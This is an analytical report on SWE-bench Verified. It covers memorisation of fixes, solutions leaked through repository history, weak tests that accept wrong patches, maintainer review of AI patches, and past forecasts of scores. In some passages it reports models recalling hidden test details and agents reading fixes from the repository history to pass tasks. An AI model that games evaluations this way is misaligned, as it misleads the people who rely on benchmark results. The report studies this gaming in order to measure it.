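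Repairs to the benchmark explain little of the rise in solve rates. According to Epoch AI, the creators of SWE-bench have fixed many tasks that did not run reliably, but those repairs addressed installation problems rather than requirements missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu still found strict tests throughout SWE-bench Verified in November 2026.

A second explanation is that many of the tasks were hard, but a solver could reasonably guess what the tests required. This seems especially plausible for wide tests. A programmer who repairs `nthroot_mod` might try other inputs, discover that it also fails for composite moduli, and fix that too. Anthropic credits its recent gains to more thorough checking, which would help with such tests.

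Guessing is less likely to work when a test requires an arbitrary value. In django-16667, a form for choosing dates crashed if someone submitted an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, also prevents the crash but fails the test.

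Knowing a project's conventions can make such guesses much better, because existing code may suggest how the maintainers would word an error message or order a list. Four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had classed as fair before testing their method turned out to have tests with unstated requirements of this kind, including an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed these tests anyway, so the agents had generally made the expected choice.

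Results on SWE-bench Pro provide some evidence that models can pass broken tasks by guessing or following conventions. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it. The engineers' count of 249 broken tasks includes about 69 where the main fault was a test that accepted incomplete fixes, which should make a task easier. If the other 180 were impossible, no model could score above 75%, but the best score was 80.3%, which requires solving at least 36 of them. OpenAI had found much less memorisation on Pro than on Verified, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for this result. However, 36 is only a fifth of the 180 tasks, while Opus 5 solved at least four fifths of OpenAI's 82 on Verified.

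The remaining explanation is that models remember the original fixes. OpenAI interpreted GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks it considered almost impossible this way. In pylint-4551, a model cannot find the name `get_annotation` in the old code because the function did not exist, but it could guess the name because the same file of helper functions contains `get_visibility`. The totals are consistent with memory playing a large role, but also with a mixture of memory, better guesses and knowledge of conventions.

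Results for individual tasks would help separate these explanations, particularly results for pylint-4661. In that task, a user asked Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts data in `~/.local/share`. The test expects the user's cache directory instead, so a patch that follows the issue fails. None of the top 30 submissions solved the task, but all 30 patches passed when Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test to accept other sensible locations. A newer model that passes the original test has probably memorized the fix, although it could also have chosen the cache directory because it is a reasonable place for the data.

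Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to reproduce such hidden details from the issue alone, then again with access to the repository. A model that gives an arbitrary detail without seeing the code is probably recalling it, while one that needs the code may be inferring it from conventions. Repeating the question would help distinguish the two, because guessed answers should vary more than remembered ones. Developers could also test models on equally unfair tasks from pull requests newer than the training data. Models that guess well should still pass many of these, while models that depend on memory should do much worse. To measure the effect of repairs, developers could run the same older model on the original and current versions of Verified.

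## Memorised fixes and leaked solutions

OpenAI's other reason for dropping Verified was that models had seen some of the answers in training. A remembered fix helps most when the tests require something the issue doesn't mention, but it could help on any task.

### How the fixes reach the training data

SWE-bench uses 12 popular Python projects, and developers train language models on large collections of public code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that these collections usually include recent copies of each project, because a model trained on old copies would suggest outdated functions. Most of the benchmark's fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training data from 2024 or later. A recent copy of Django therefore already contains the two lines that repair the login bug, as ordinary code not marked as a fix.

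Wu and colleagues tested whether models had been trained on the benchmark's projects by asking them to complete rare snippets that occur repeatedly in each project. Every commercial model tested succeeded often enough to indicate that it had. The projects' bug reports, pull requests and release notes are also public, as is the benchmark itself, including its gold patches.

A model may learn about a project from its training data, for example that Django's login code is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. It may also have seen the bug report and the discussion below it, or even the fix, including the lines that the maintainers added. Knowing the project is ordinary expertise and would help just as much with a new Django bug, though not with a company's private code. Knowing the fix helps only with that one task, so it raises the score without making the model more useful.

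An issue can also reveal the fix, as the Django login report does. Every system reads the issue, so it can use such a fix without having memorised it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches generated by SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which the issue contained the complete solution in 33% of cases. Among tasks whose fixes were probably missing from the training data, Wu and colleagues found 61 that all ten leading submissions solved and 25 that all ten failed. The issue hinted at the solution in 21 of the 61 solved tasks, while none of the 25 failed tasks had an explicit hint.

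### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. The three were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in versions chosen to exclude reasoning models. For each task, the procedure was:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, issue text, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the model for up to 15 turns. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the model's answer.
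3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task beyond what the question had supplied, from "none" to "strong".
4. A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model, and the examples are not equally convincing.

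Gemini 3 Flash provides the clearest example. Django's username check accepted names ending in a line break because its pattern ended in `$`. Given only the ID django-11099, the model described this bug and wrote a patch, with the right line numbers, that replaced `$` with `\Z`. Nobody could work that out from an ID, so the model must have memorised it.

GPT-5.2 wrote the two lines of the gold patch when given the login task's ID and part of the issue's title. Those lines also appear in the issue, so the model may have remembered only the issue. It put them in the wrong place, before the step that copies an email address into the username variable. OpenAI calls the model's output the exact gold patch, but that output would fail an existing test that logs in with an email address.

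Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a passage of code that the fix for an Astropy bug deletes. That passage was in the pre-fix repository, where any agent could read it, and the question had already described the behaviour that the fix removed. The answer shows close knowledge of the project more than knowledge of the fix.

The probe shows what models can recall when a program that has the answer questions them persistently. It does not measure how often they recall a fix during an ordinary attempt, or how many points this adds to their scores. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong evidence of recall.

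OpenAI found one case of a model relying on memory in an ordinary attempt. The tests for django-14725 require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had perhaps added this option around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that its copy of the code might be from just before then. It decided to add the option because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the model remembered Django's release notes. Knowing the option's name was enough to meet the hidden requirement, so the model did not need to remember the patch itself.

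OpenAI presents this as an example from the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. If the model solved all 31 from memory in a single run, they would account for 6.2 points of its score. However, OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them.

### Recall without the repository

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) compared Verified with similar tasks that models were less likely to have memorised. In the first test, ten models from 2024 and 2025 received only the project's name and the issue, and had to name a file that the gold patch edits. The table shows the results averaged over the ten models.

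| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Correct file | Correct file when the issue mentions no path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of the full set | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |

The best model on Verified, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks without access to any code.

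Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both individual tasks and the 12 projects. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. Models did much better on old issues from these projects than on new ones. But they did no better on the new ones than on issues from other popular projects such as NumPy and pandas, as they should have if they knew the 12 projects unusually well. The gap between old and new issues probably isn't due to the new ones being vaguer, since models did nearly as well on the rest of the full SWE-bench set as on SWE-bench Verified, and the rest includes many issues that OpenAI's annotators had found vague. However, file moves may contribute to the gap, because a model may name a path that used to be correct.

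Agents tend to go almost straight to the right file. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. Memorised fixes would produce this pattern, but so would clear reports of bugs that need only small fixes.

For the second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the human-written version. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, with 35% on Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects.

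A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so this overlap may come from knowing the project. The researchers therefore also compared the answers with the unrepaired functions. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version, but only by a few percentage points. On newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the unrepaired version. This suggests the models had some memory of the fixes themselves, but much less than the 35% might imply.

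In the third test, the models received the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. Liang and colleagues counted a task as memorised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of tasks memorised ranged from 12% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for Claude Opus 4, and it rose with each generation of Claude models. Guessing could account for part of the result, because some of these passages may be short and predictable, and the researchers did not run this test on newer tasks.

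Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data make the benchmark invalid. He points out that scores began near 0% although the answers were already public. This is a good argument about the models of 2023, and the benchmark's creators also found no clear drop in scores on newer tasks that year. It is weak evidence about later models, which reproduce more of the code.

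### The same bugs in a disguised repository

None of these tests measures a resolve rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, compared agents' scores on the original tasks with their scores on disguised versions of the same tasks. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, changes four things:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and another checks that the meaning is the same.
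2. A translation program gives the project's files, classes and functions new names. For instance, `QuerySet`, a Django class for database queries, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates its commands back, so the real code keeps its old names.
3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within the files that the gold patch edits.
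4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

For the third and fourth changes, the researchers ran the tests and kept a version only if the bug was still present and everything else still worked. They also had people inspect 100 examples of each change. They made three disguised versions of every task, ran all models in mini-SWE-agent, and averaged the results.

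| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46 → 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11 → 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51 → 92 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Chen and colleagues identified these by revealing each issue to the models piece by piece while experts looked for correct details the models had not yet received. For every model, the experts found clear signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. If the disguise had no effect on the other 200 tasks, Gemini's drop on all 500 would be 8.6 points.

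The new names caused most of the drop, lowering the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Reordering or rewriting the code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewording the issue made no difference for two of the three models. This suggests that the scores depended more on familiarity with the project than on recognition of the issue's wording. The models may still have memorised the fixes, because a model that memorised a fix under the old names may fail to match it to the renamed code.

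The agents also needed far more steps, and used more than 80% of the extra ones to find and read code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

The disguise might slow down even a programmer who had never used Django, because good names help anyone who reads code and `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a database query. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not make bugs harder to fix. But they tested one model, which solved only 19 tasks. If it had lost the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

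Chen and colleagues did not test any model from the top of the ranking, so one cannot simply subtract the drops from a score of 97%. The strongest model they tested lost the least. GPT-5.1 also scored 25 points lower on the original tasks than in Vals AI's tests with the same scaffold, so the settings must have been quite different.

### Tasks whose fixes had disappeared

Wu and colleagues used existing leaderboard results to estimate the effect of memorisation. They looked for tasks whose fix the maintainers had removed or rewritten before the end of a model's training data. A model trained on a recent copy of the project would not have seen these fixes. Between 128 and 174 of the 500 tasks met this condition, depending on the model.

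The table gives the best submission for each model. The last column, calculated from the same results, adjusts for difficulty.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Tasks whose fix had disappeared | Adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| o3 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
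| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The last column adjusts for difficulty because the tasks in the third column are harder. For Claude 4, 14% of them are estimated to take one to four hours, compared with 8% of Verified as a whole. The adjustment weights the success rate for each difficulty group by that group's share of Verified. This reduces Claude 4's drop from 6.7 points to 2.9, which could easily be chance with only 174 tasks.

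Wu and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on memory for harder bugs, since scores on the tasks rated at one to four hours fell by at least a fifth. However, only 25 of those tasks remained for Claude 4. It solved six, and would have solved about eight at its usual rate.

The gap has shrunk since GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models generalising better. Memorisation raises a model's score only on tasks it could not otherwise solve, and better models have fewer of those. Its effect on scores could therefore shrink even while models memorise more code, as the Claude models did in Liang and colleagues' third test.

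The method could also underestimate the effect. A fix that has disappeared from the project may still be in an older copy, a discussion or the published benchmark, where a model might have seen it.

A model may not use a fix even if it was in the training data. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten leading submissions failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents did not find the right place to edit. One bug needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but an agent rewrote part of Django's database code instead.

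### Anthropic's screening of its own results

Anthropic tries to remove benchmark material from its training data, but its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports signs of memorisation in the model's patches for Verified, Multilingual and Pro. In one task, the model worked out and tested its own solution, but its patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the human fix.

To check for memorisation, a Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it was memorised. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other solutions were possible, and discounted similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorised, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

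At a probability cutoff of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos Preview also kept a substantial lead at every other cutoff.

This is fairly strong evidence that copied fixes did not produce most of the jump in April 2026. It is weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a model can use one remembered detail, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, and write the rest of the patch differently. When Anthropic put the removed tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder fixes, which the older models could not work out.

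The number of tasks the filter removed gives a rough lower limit for the score. If Mythos Preview would have failed all of those tasks without memorisation, its 93.9% would fall to between 80% and 86%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the model could surely have solved many of them anyway.

### Fixes left in the repository's history

An agent can also find a fix without having memorised it. In some test environments, the repository's history once included changes made after the bug report, so an agent with a shell could list them and read the human fix.

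Evaluators now remove the later history before a run, as Cognition did for Devin and Epoch AI does in its own tests. Unlike recalling a fix from memory, reading it from the history leaves commands in the record of the run that an evaluator can search for. There seems to be no published estimate of how many points this leak added to earlier scores. It cannot have affected the retrieval baselines of 2023, because those models could not run commands.

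## Patches that pass the tests but would not be accepted

Some patches pass every required test and fix the example in the bug report but leave part of the bug in place, or break something the tests don't cover. Others work, but the project's maintainers would send them back because of how the code is written. Both kinds count as solved, which raises scores, though tests that reject correct fixes lower them.

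### How a wrong patch passes

SymPy, the algebra library, has a class for points in the plane that rejects imaginary coordinates. A user reported that the point (1, 2) triggered the "imaginary coordinates" error when automatic evaluation was off. The cause was a faulty check that treated every coordinate as imaginary in that mode.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an issue in which a check meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates wrongly raised an error. The gold patch corrects the check, while the patch from an agent called CodeStory skips it whenever evaluation is off. CodeStory's patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let the class accept imaginary coordinates in that mode. The paper exposed the mistake with a test that tries to create such a point.

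The marking program also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass, even if the project has a test for that part.

Tests can also miss side effects. In one Django task, an agent fixed the reported crash but also repeated a neighbouring line, which put duplicate entries in a list. No test checks style or design. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) points out that an agent can pass every test with code that a reviewer would immediately reject, such as code that duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions.

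### Checking the passing patches again

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually reviewed SWE-agent's 251 passing patches and found leaked solutions in a third of them. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch.

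Their headline result is a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but these 78 patches account for less than half of that drop. The researchers also removed the 82 patches with leaked solutions, and 35 others because they could not confirm from the logs that all tests had passed. Removing only the 78 would leave a score of 9.1%. On Verified, they reported a fall from 22.4% to 10.0%, but removing only the incorrect and incomplete patches gives 17.4%.

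Some of their judgements are doubtful. One patch they judged incorrect was meant to let a Django class list its items in reverse order. According to the paper, the gold patch reverses a dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys, so the two patches should give the same result.

Wang, Pradel and Liu relied more on running code. They first ran all of each project's tests, instead of only the tests in the changed files, on 877 passing patches for Verified from three agents. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

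One study used GPT-4o mini to write tests meant to pass with either the agent's patch or the gold patch and fail with the other. The researchers ran each test 20 times per patch to exclude tests with unstable results. By this method, 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the gold patch.

A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behaviour in question. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by about 6.4 percentage points. If the undecided patches were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

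*UTBoost*, whose copy of the December 2024 leaderboard supplied the early Verified scores, found far fewer wrong patches. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on the gold patch and the agents' patches. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak.

One weak test checked whether Seaborn, a plotting library, could fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test left out the same points from both *x* and *y*. An agent's patch passed it but raised an error when only *x* had missing values.

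Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks and added new ones. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The researchers also repaired the program that reads test results, which had sometimes mistaken a line of description for the name of a test. Together, the new tests and the repair exposed 169 wrong patches on Verified and changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the second-placed agent.

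*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study from partly the same team, searched much harder for weak tests. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the gold patch affects, then to invent subtly wrong patches that still passed and write further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 submissions of December 2025. The leading submission's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

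| Study | Patches examined | Wrong patches found | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent, full set | 31% | 3.4 points, counting weak tests only |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from three agents, Verified | about 11% (estimate) | 6.4 points on average |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Passing patches from 45 agents, Verified | 169 patches | 1.4 points for the leader |
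| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents, Verified | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |

The highest of the Verified figures probably counts some acceptable patches as unacceptable. In one Django task, the issue is a request for a new way to pass a password to a database program. The gold patch also converts the password to text, and Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that is a number. That test rejected 25 patches that lacked the conversion. Handling such a password is sensible, but it is not part of the request as they summarise it, so the new test is somewhat unfair in the same way as Verified's wide tests.

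The researchers found tests tied too closely to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers it to 15.2%.

### What maintainers would merge

Stronger tests still cannot show whether code is clear or fits a project. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. Two maintained scikit-learn, one maintained the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintained the testing tool pytest.

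The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The review worked as follows:

1. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix.
2. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who or what had written them. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but could not run the project's usual checks.
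3. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any refusal. METR asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking new tests.
4. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as refused.

The fourth step could underrate the models if maintainers would have merged some of the patches that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate made little difference to the results, though the 31 patches were not a random sample.

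Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these years earlier, yet the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%, or half the human level.

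On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The models passed an average of about 57% of the tasks, so the adjusted gap implies that maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches, and the unadjusted gap implies about 61%.

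The maintainers refused some patches for failing to solve the issue, some for breaking other code and others for being poorly written, for example by being too wordy or ignoring the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the core problem. More of Opus 4's refused patches had only quality problems, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

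The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect that maintainer's strictness as much as the project.

METR cautions against reading the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch and could not revise it after feedback, as human contributors usually can. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The human patches had an advantage because they were the versions the projects had finally merged, and a maintainer might have recognised some of them.

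### Whether acceptance rose as fast as scores

In METR's data, acceptance rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5 points). The 95% interval runs from about 20 points slower to 1 point faster, so the difference could be due to chance.

The result also depends on the choice of models and projects. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which left out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the test score. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is widening.

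### Converting a score into an acceptance rate

Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study. Subtracting METR's average gap gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 53.0%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 58.3%.

This simple subtraction is probably too generous. A model that passes more tests also has more passing patches for maintainers to refuse, so the gap should grow with the score. If maintainers refuse the same share of passing patches at every score, the estimate is

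77.2 × (57 − 24.2) / 57 = 44.4%

METR's standard error omits the uncertainty in the human baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 6.8 points. Including this error gives a range of roughly 33% to 56% for the proportional estimate. Even this range is too narrow, because four maintainers cannot represent the reviewers of all 12 projects.

The 44.4% is also relative to human patches. These maintainers would accept the model's first patch on only an estimated 30% of tasks.

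Applying the same proportion to Claude Opus 5's 97.0% would give an adjusted rate of 56%. This assumes its passing patches are no better than those of models from 2024 and 2025, and METR's study provides no evidence for that assumption.

### Evidence about newer agents

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each. A submission earns points for meeting weighted criteria but gets zero if it fails any criterion marked essential, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

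Cognition reported that even the most capable models struggled with the tasks. This suggests that writing mergeable code was still difficult for them in 2026, but because the tasks are deliberately hard, the scores cannot be converted into an acceptance rate for SWE-bench Verified.

Records from real projects contain real review decisions, but they cover many kinds of work. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests by AI agents, in which acceptance rates range from 35% to 64%. Maintainers can decline a working change because they do not want it, so these rates do not measure correctness alone.

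Even accepted patches can be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same repositories. About 70% of the fixes to the agent pull requests came from the same agent.

Some maintainers have seen AI fixes improve. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) writes that early AI fixes to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, were not worth merging, but that over the past year AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right. He estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the project's pull requests. His account covers one project and gives no acceptance rate.

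## Forecasts of Verified scores and what happened

Most published forecasts of Verified scores for 2025 were too high. Forecasters had mostly predicted between 85% and 94%, but the record at the end of that year was 80.9%. Models reached all of the predicted levels in the first half of 2026, three to seven months late.

### Who predicted what

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the earliest forecasts in an interview in late 2024, soon after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he first guesses that models will probably reach 90% in another year, and later guesses at least 90% in another ten months. He adds that progress will soon start to slow because a score cannot go above 100%.

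The largest group of forecasters answered a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024. One question in its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) was about the best performance on Verified by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part and their median answer was 88%. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a random sample. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

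Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey even though her forecasts were also too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she registered the forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3.

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, had several questions about Verified, but so few people answered them that one or two newcomers could move the median a long way. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), ten forecasters gave a median of 94.2% in February 2025, with quartiles of 90.5% and 96.9%. Nine forecasters contributed to *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), where the median date in February 2025 was 29 July 2025. Fifteen contributed to *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench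 (Verified Version)* (2024), where the forecast in September 2025 was 7 January 2026.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to superintelligence within about two years. It forecasts in a footnote that agents will score 85% on Verified by mid-2025. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a statistical forecast that in January 2026 the best agents would score 87% and models in a plain scaffold would score 54%.

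| Forecast | Made | Starting score | Prediction | Actual score then | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Late 2024 | About 50% | 90% in 10 to 12 months | 77% to 81% | 5 to 7 months |
| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 3 months |
| Metaculus, date of 75% | February 2025 | 64.6% | 29 July 2025 | 72.7% | 2 months |
| Metaculus, best score | February 2025 | 64.6% | 94.2% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 5 months |
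| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 62.2% | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | 3 months |
| Pimpale and colleagues, plain scaffold | February 2025 | About 33% | 54% in January 2026 | 76.4% | About 10 months early |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 72% | 85% by the end of August 2025 | 74.5% | 7 months |
| Metaculus, date of 90% | September 2025 | 74.9% | 7 January 2026 | 80.9% | 3 months |

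Some starting scores come from the public leaderboard, others come from developers' announcements, and the 64.6% is the lower end of the range that Metaculus offered its forecasters. The outcomes are single-attempt scores. Including scores for answers selected from several attempts would make the forecasts look better, since Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% that way in May 2025.

Five of the eight levels in the table were first reached on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. No developer had clearly passed 81% before then, so forecasts of 85% and 90% came true on the same day.

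### Why forecasters use odds

In July 2025, a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user wingspan, noted that successive versions of Claude Sonnet had scored 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 72.7%. The commenter extended this steady gain of about 3.5 points per month to forecast 83% for the end of August. The same line would pass 100% in January 2026, so the trend could not continue indefinitely.

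Forecasters avoid this problem by working with the odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) if *p* is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% means odds of 1, 90% means odds of 9, and 99% means odds of 99. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep growing at a constant rate forever without the score reaching 100%. If the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line over time *t*, the score follows an S-curve:

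*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed. A tenfold rise in the odds takes a score from 1% to 9%, from 50% to 91%, or from 90% to 99%, so the curve is steepest in the middle.

One would also expect an S-curve if a benchmark has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. A slight improvement adds little to a weak model's score, because most tasks are still too hard for it. The same improvement adds a lot to an average model's score but little to a very strong model's, because few tasks are left to solve. Real scores may not follow the curve closely, though, and its top end depends on the assumption that every task is solvable.

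Amodei's forecast also looks less extreme when measured in odds. By his figures, scores had risen from 3% to 50% in the first ten months of 2024, a 32-fold rise in the odds. Reaching 90% after another ten months required a ninefold rise, so he had allowed for much slower growth. The actual rise from October 2024 to August 2025 was about threefold.

### A forecast from chat ratings

Pimpale and colleagues first predicted how highly people would rate future models in conversation, then converted that rating into a Verified score.

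The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 100-point lead means that a model should win about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers took the models that led the ratings when they came out and fitted a straight line:

rating = *c* × release date + *d*

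They then fitted an S-curve from rating to score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*g* × rating + *h*))

On the S-curve, each additional rating point multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same amount. The researchers fitted the line to only the leading models but fitted the S-curve to every model with a score, because they expected general ability to relate to benchmark results in the same way for all of them. This lets a forecast draw on more data than the leading models alone provide.

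The researchers tested the method on 38 older models by fitting the curves to the earlier ones and predicting the scores of the later ones on six benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when they predicted scores from the release date alone. Replacing the chat rating with a general score calculated from several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but some of the newest models lacked the results needed to calculate it. None of the six benchmarks involved agents, and some predictions reached only two months ahead.

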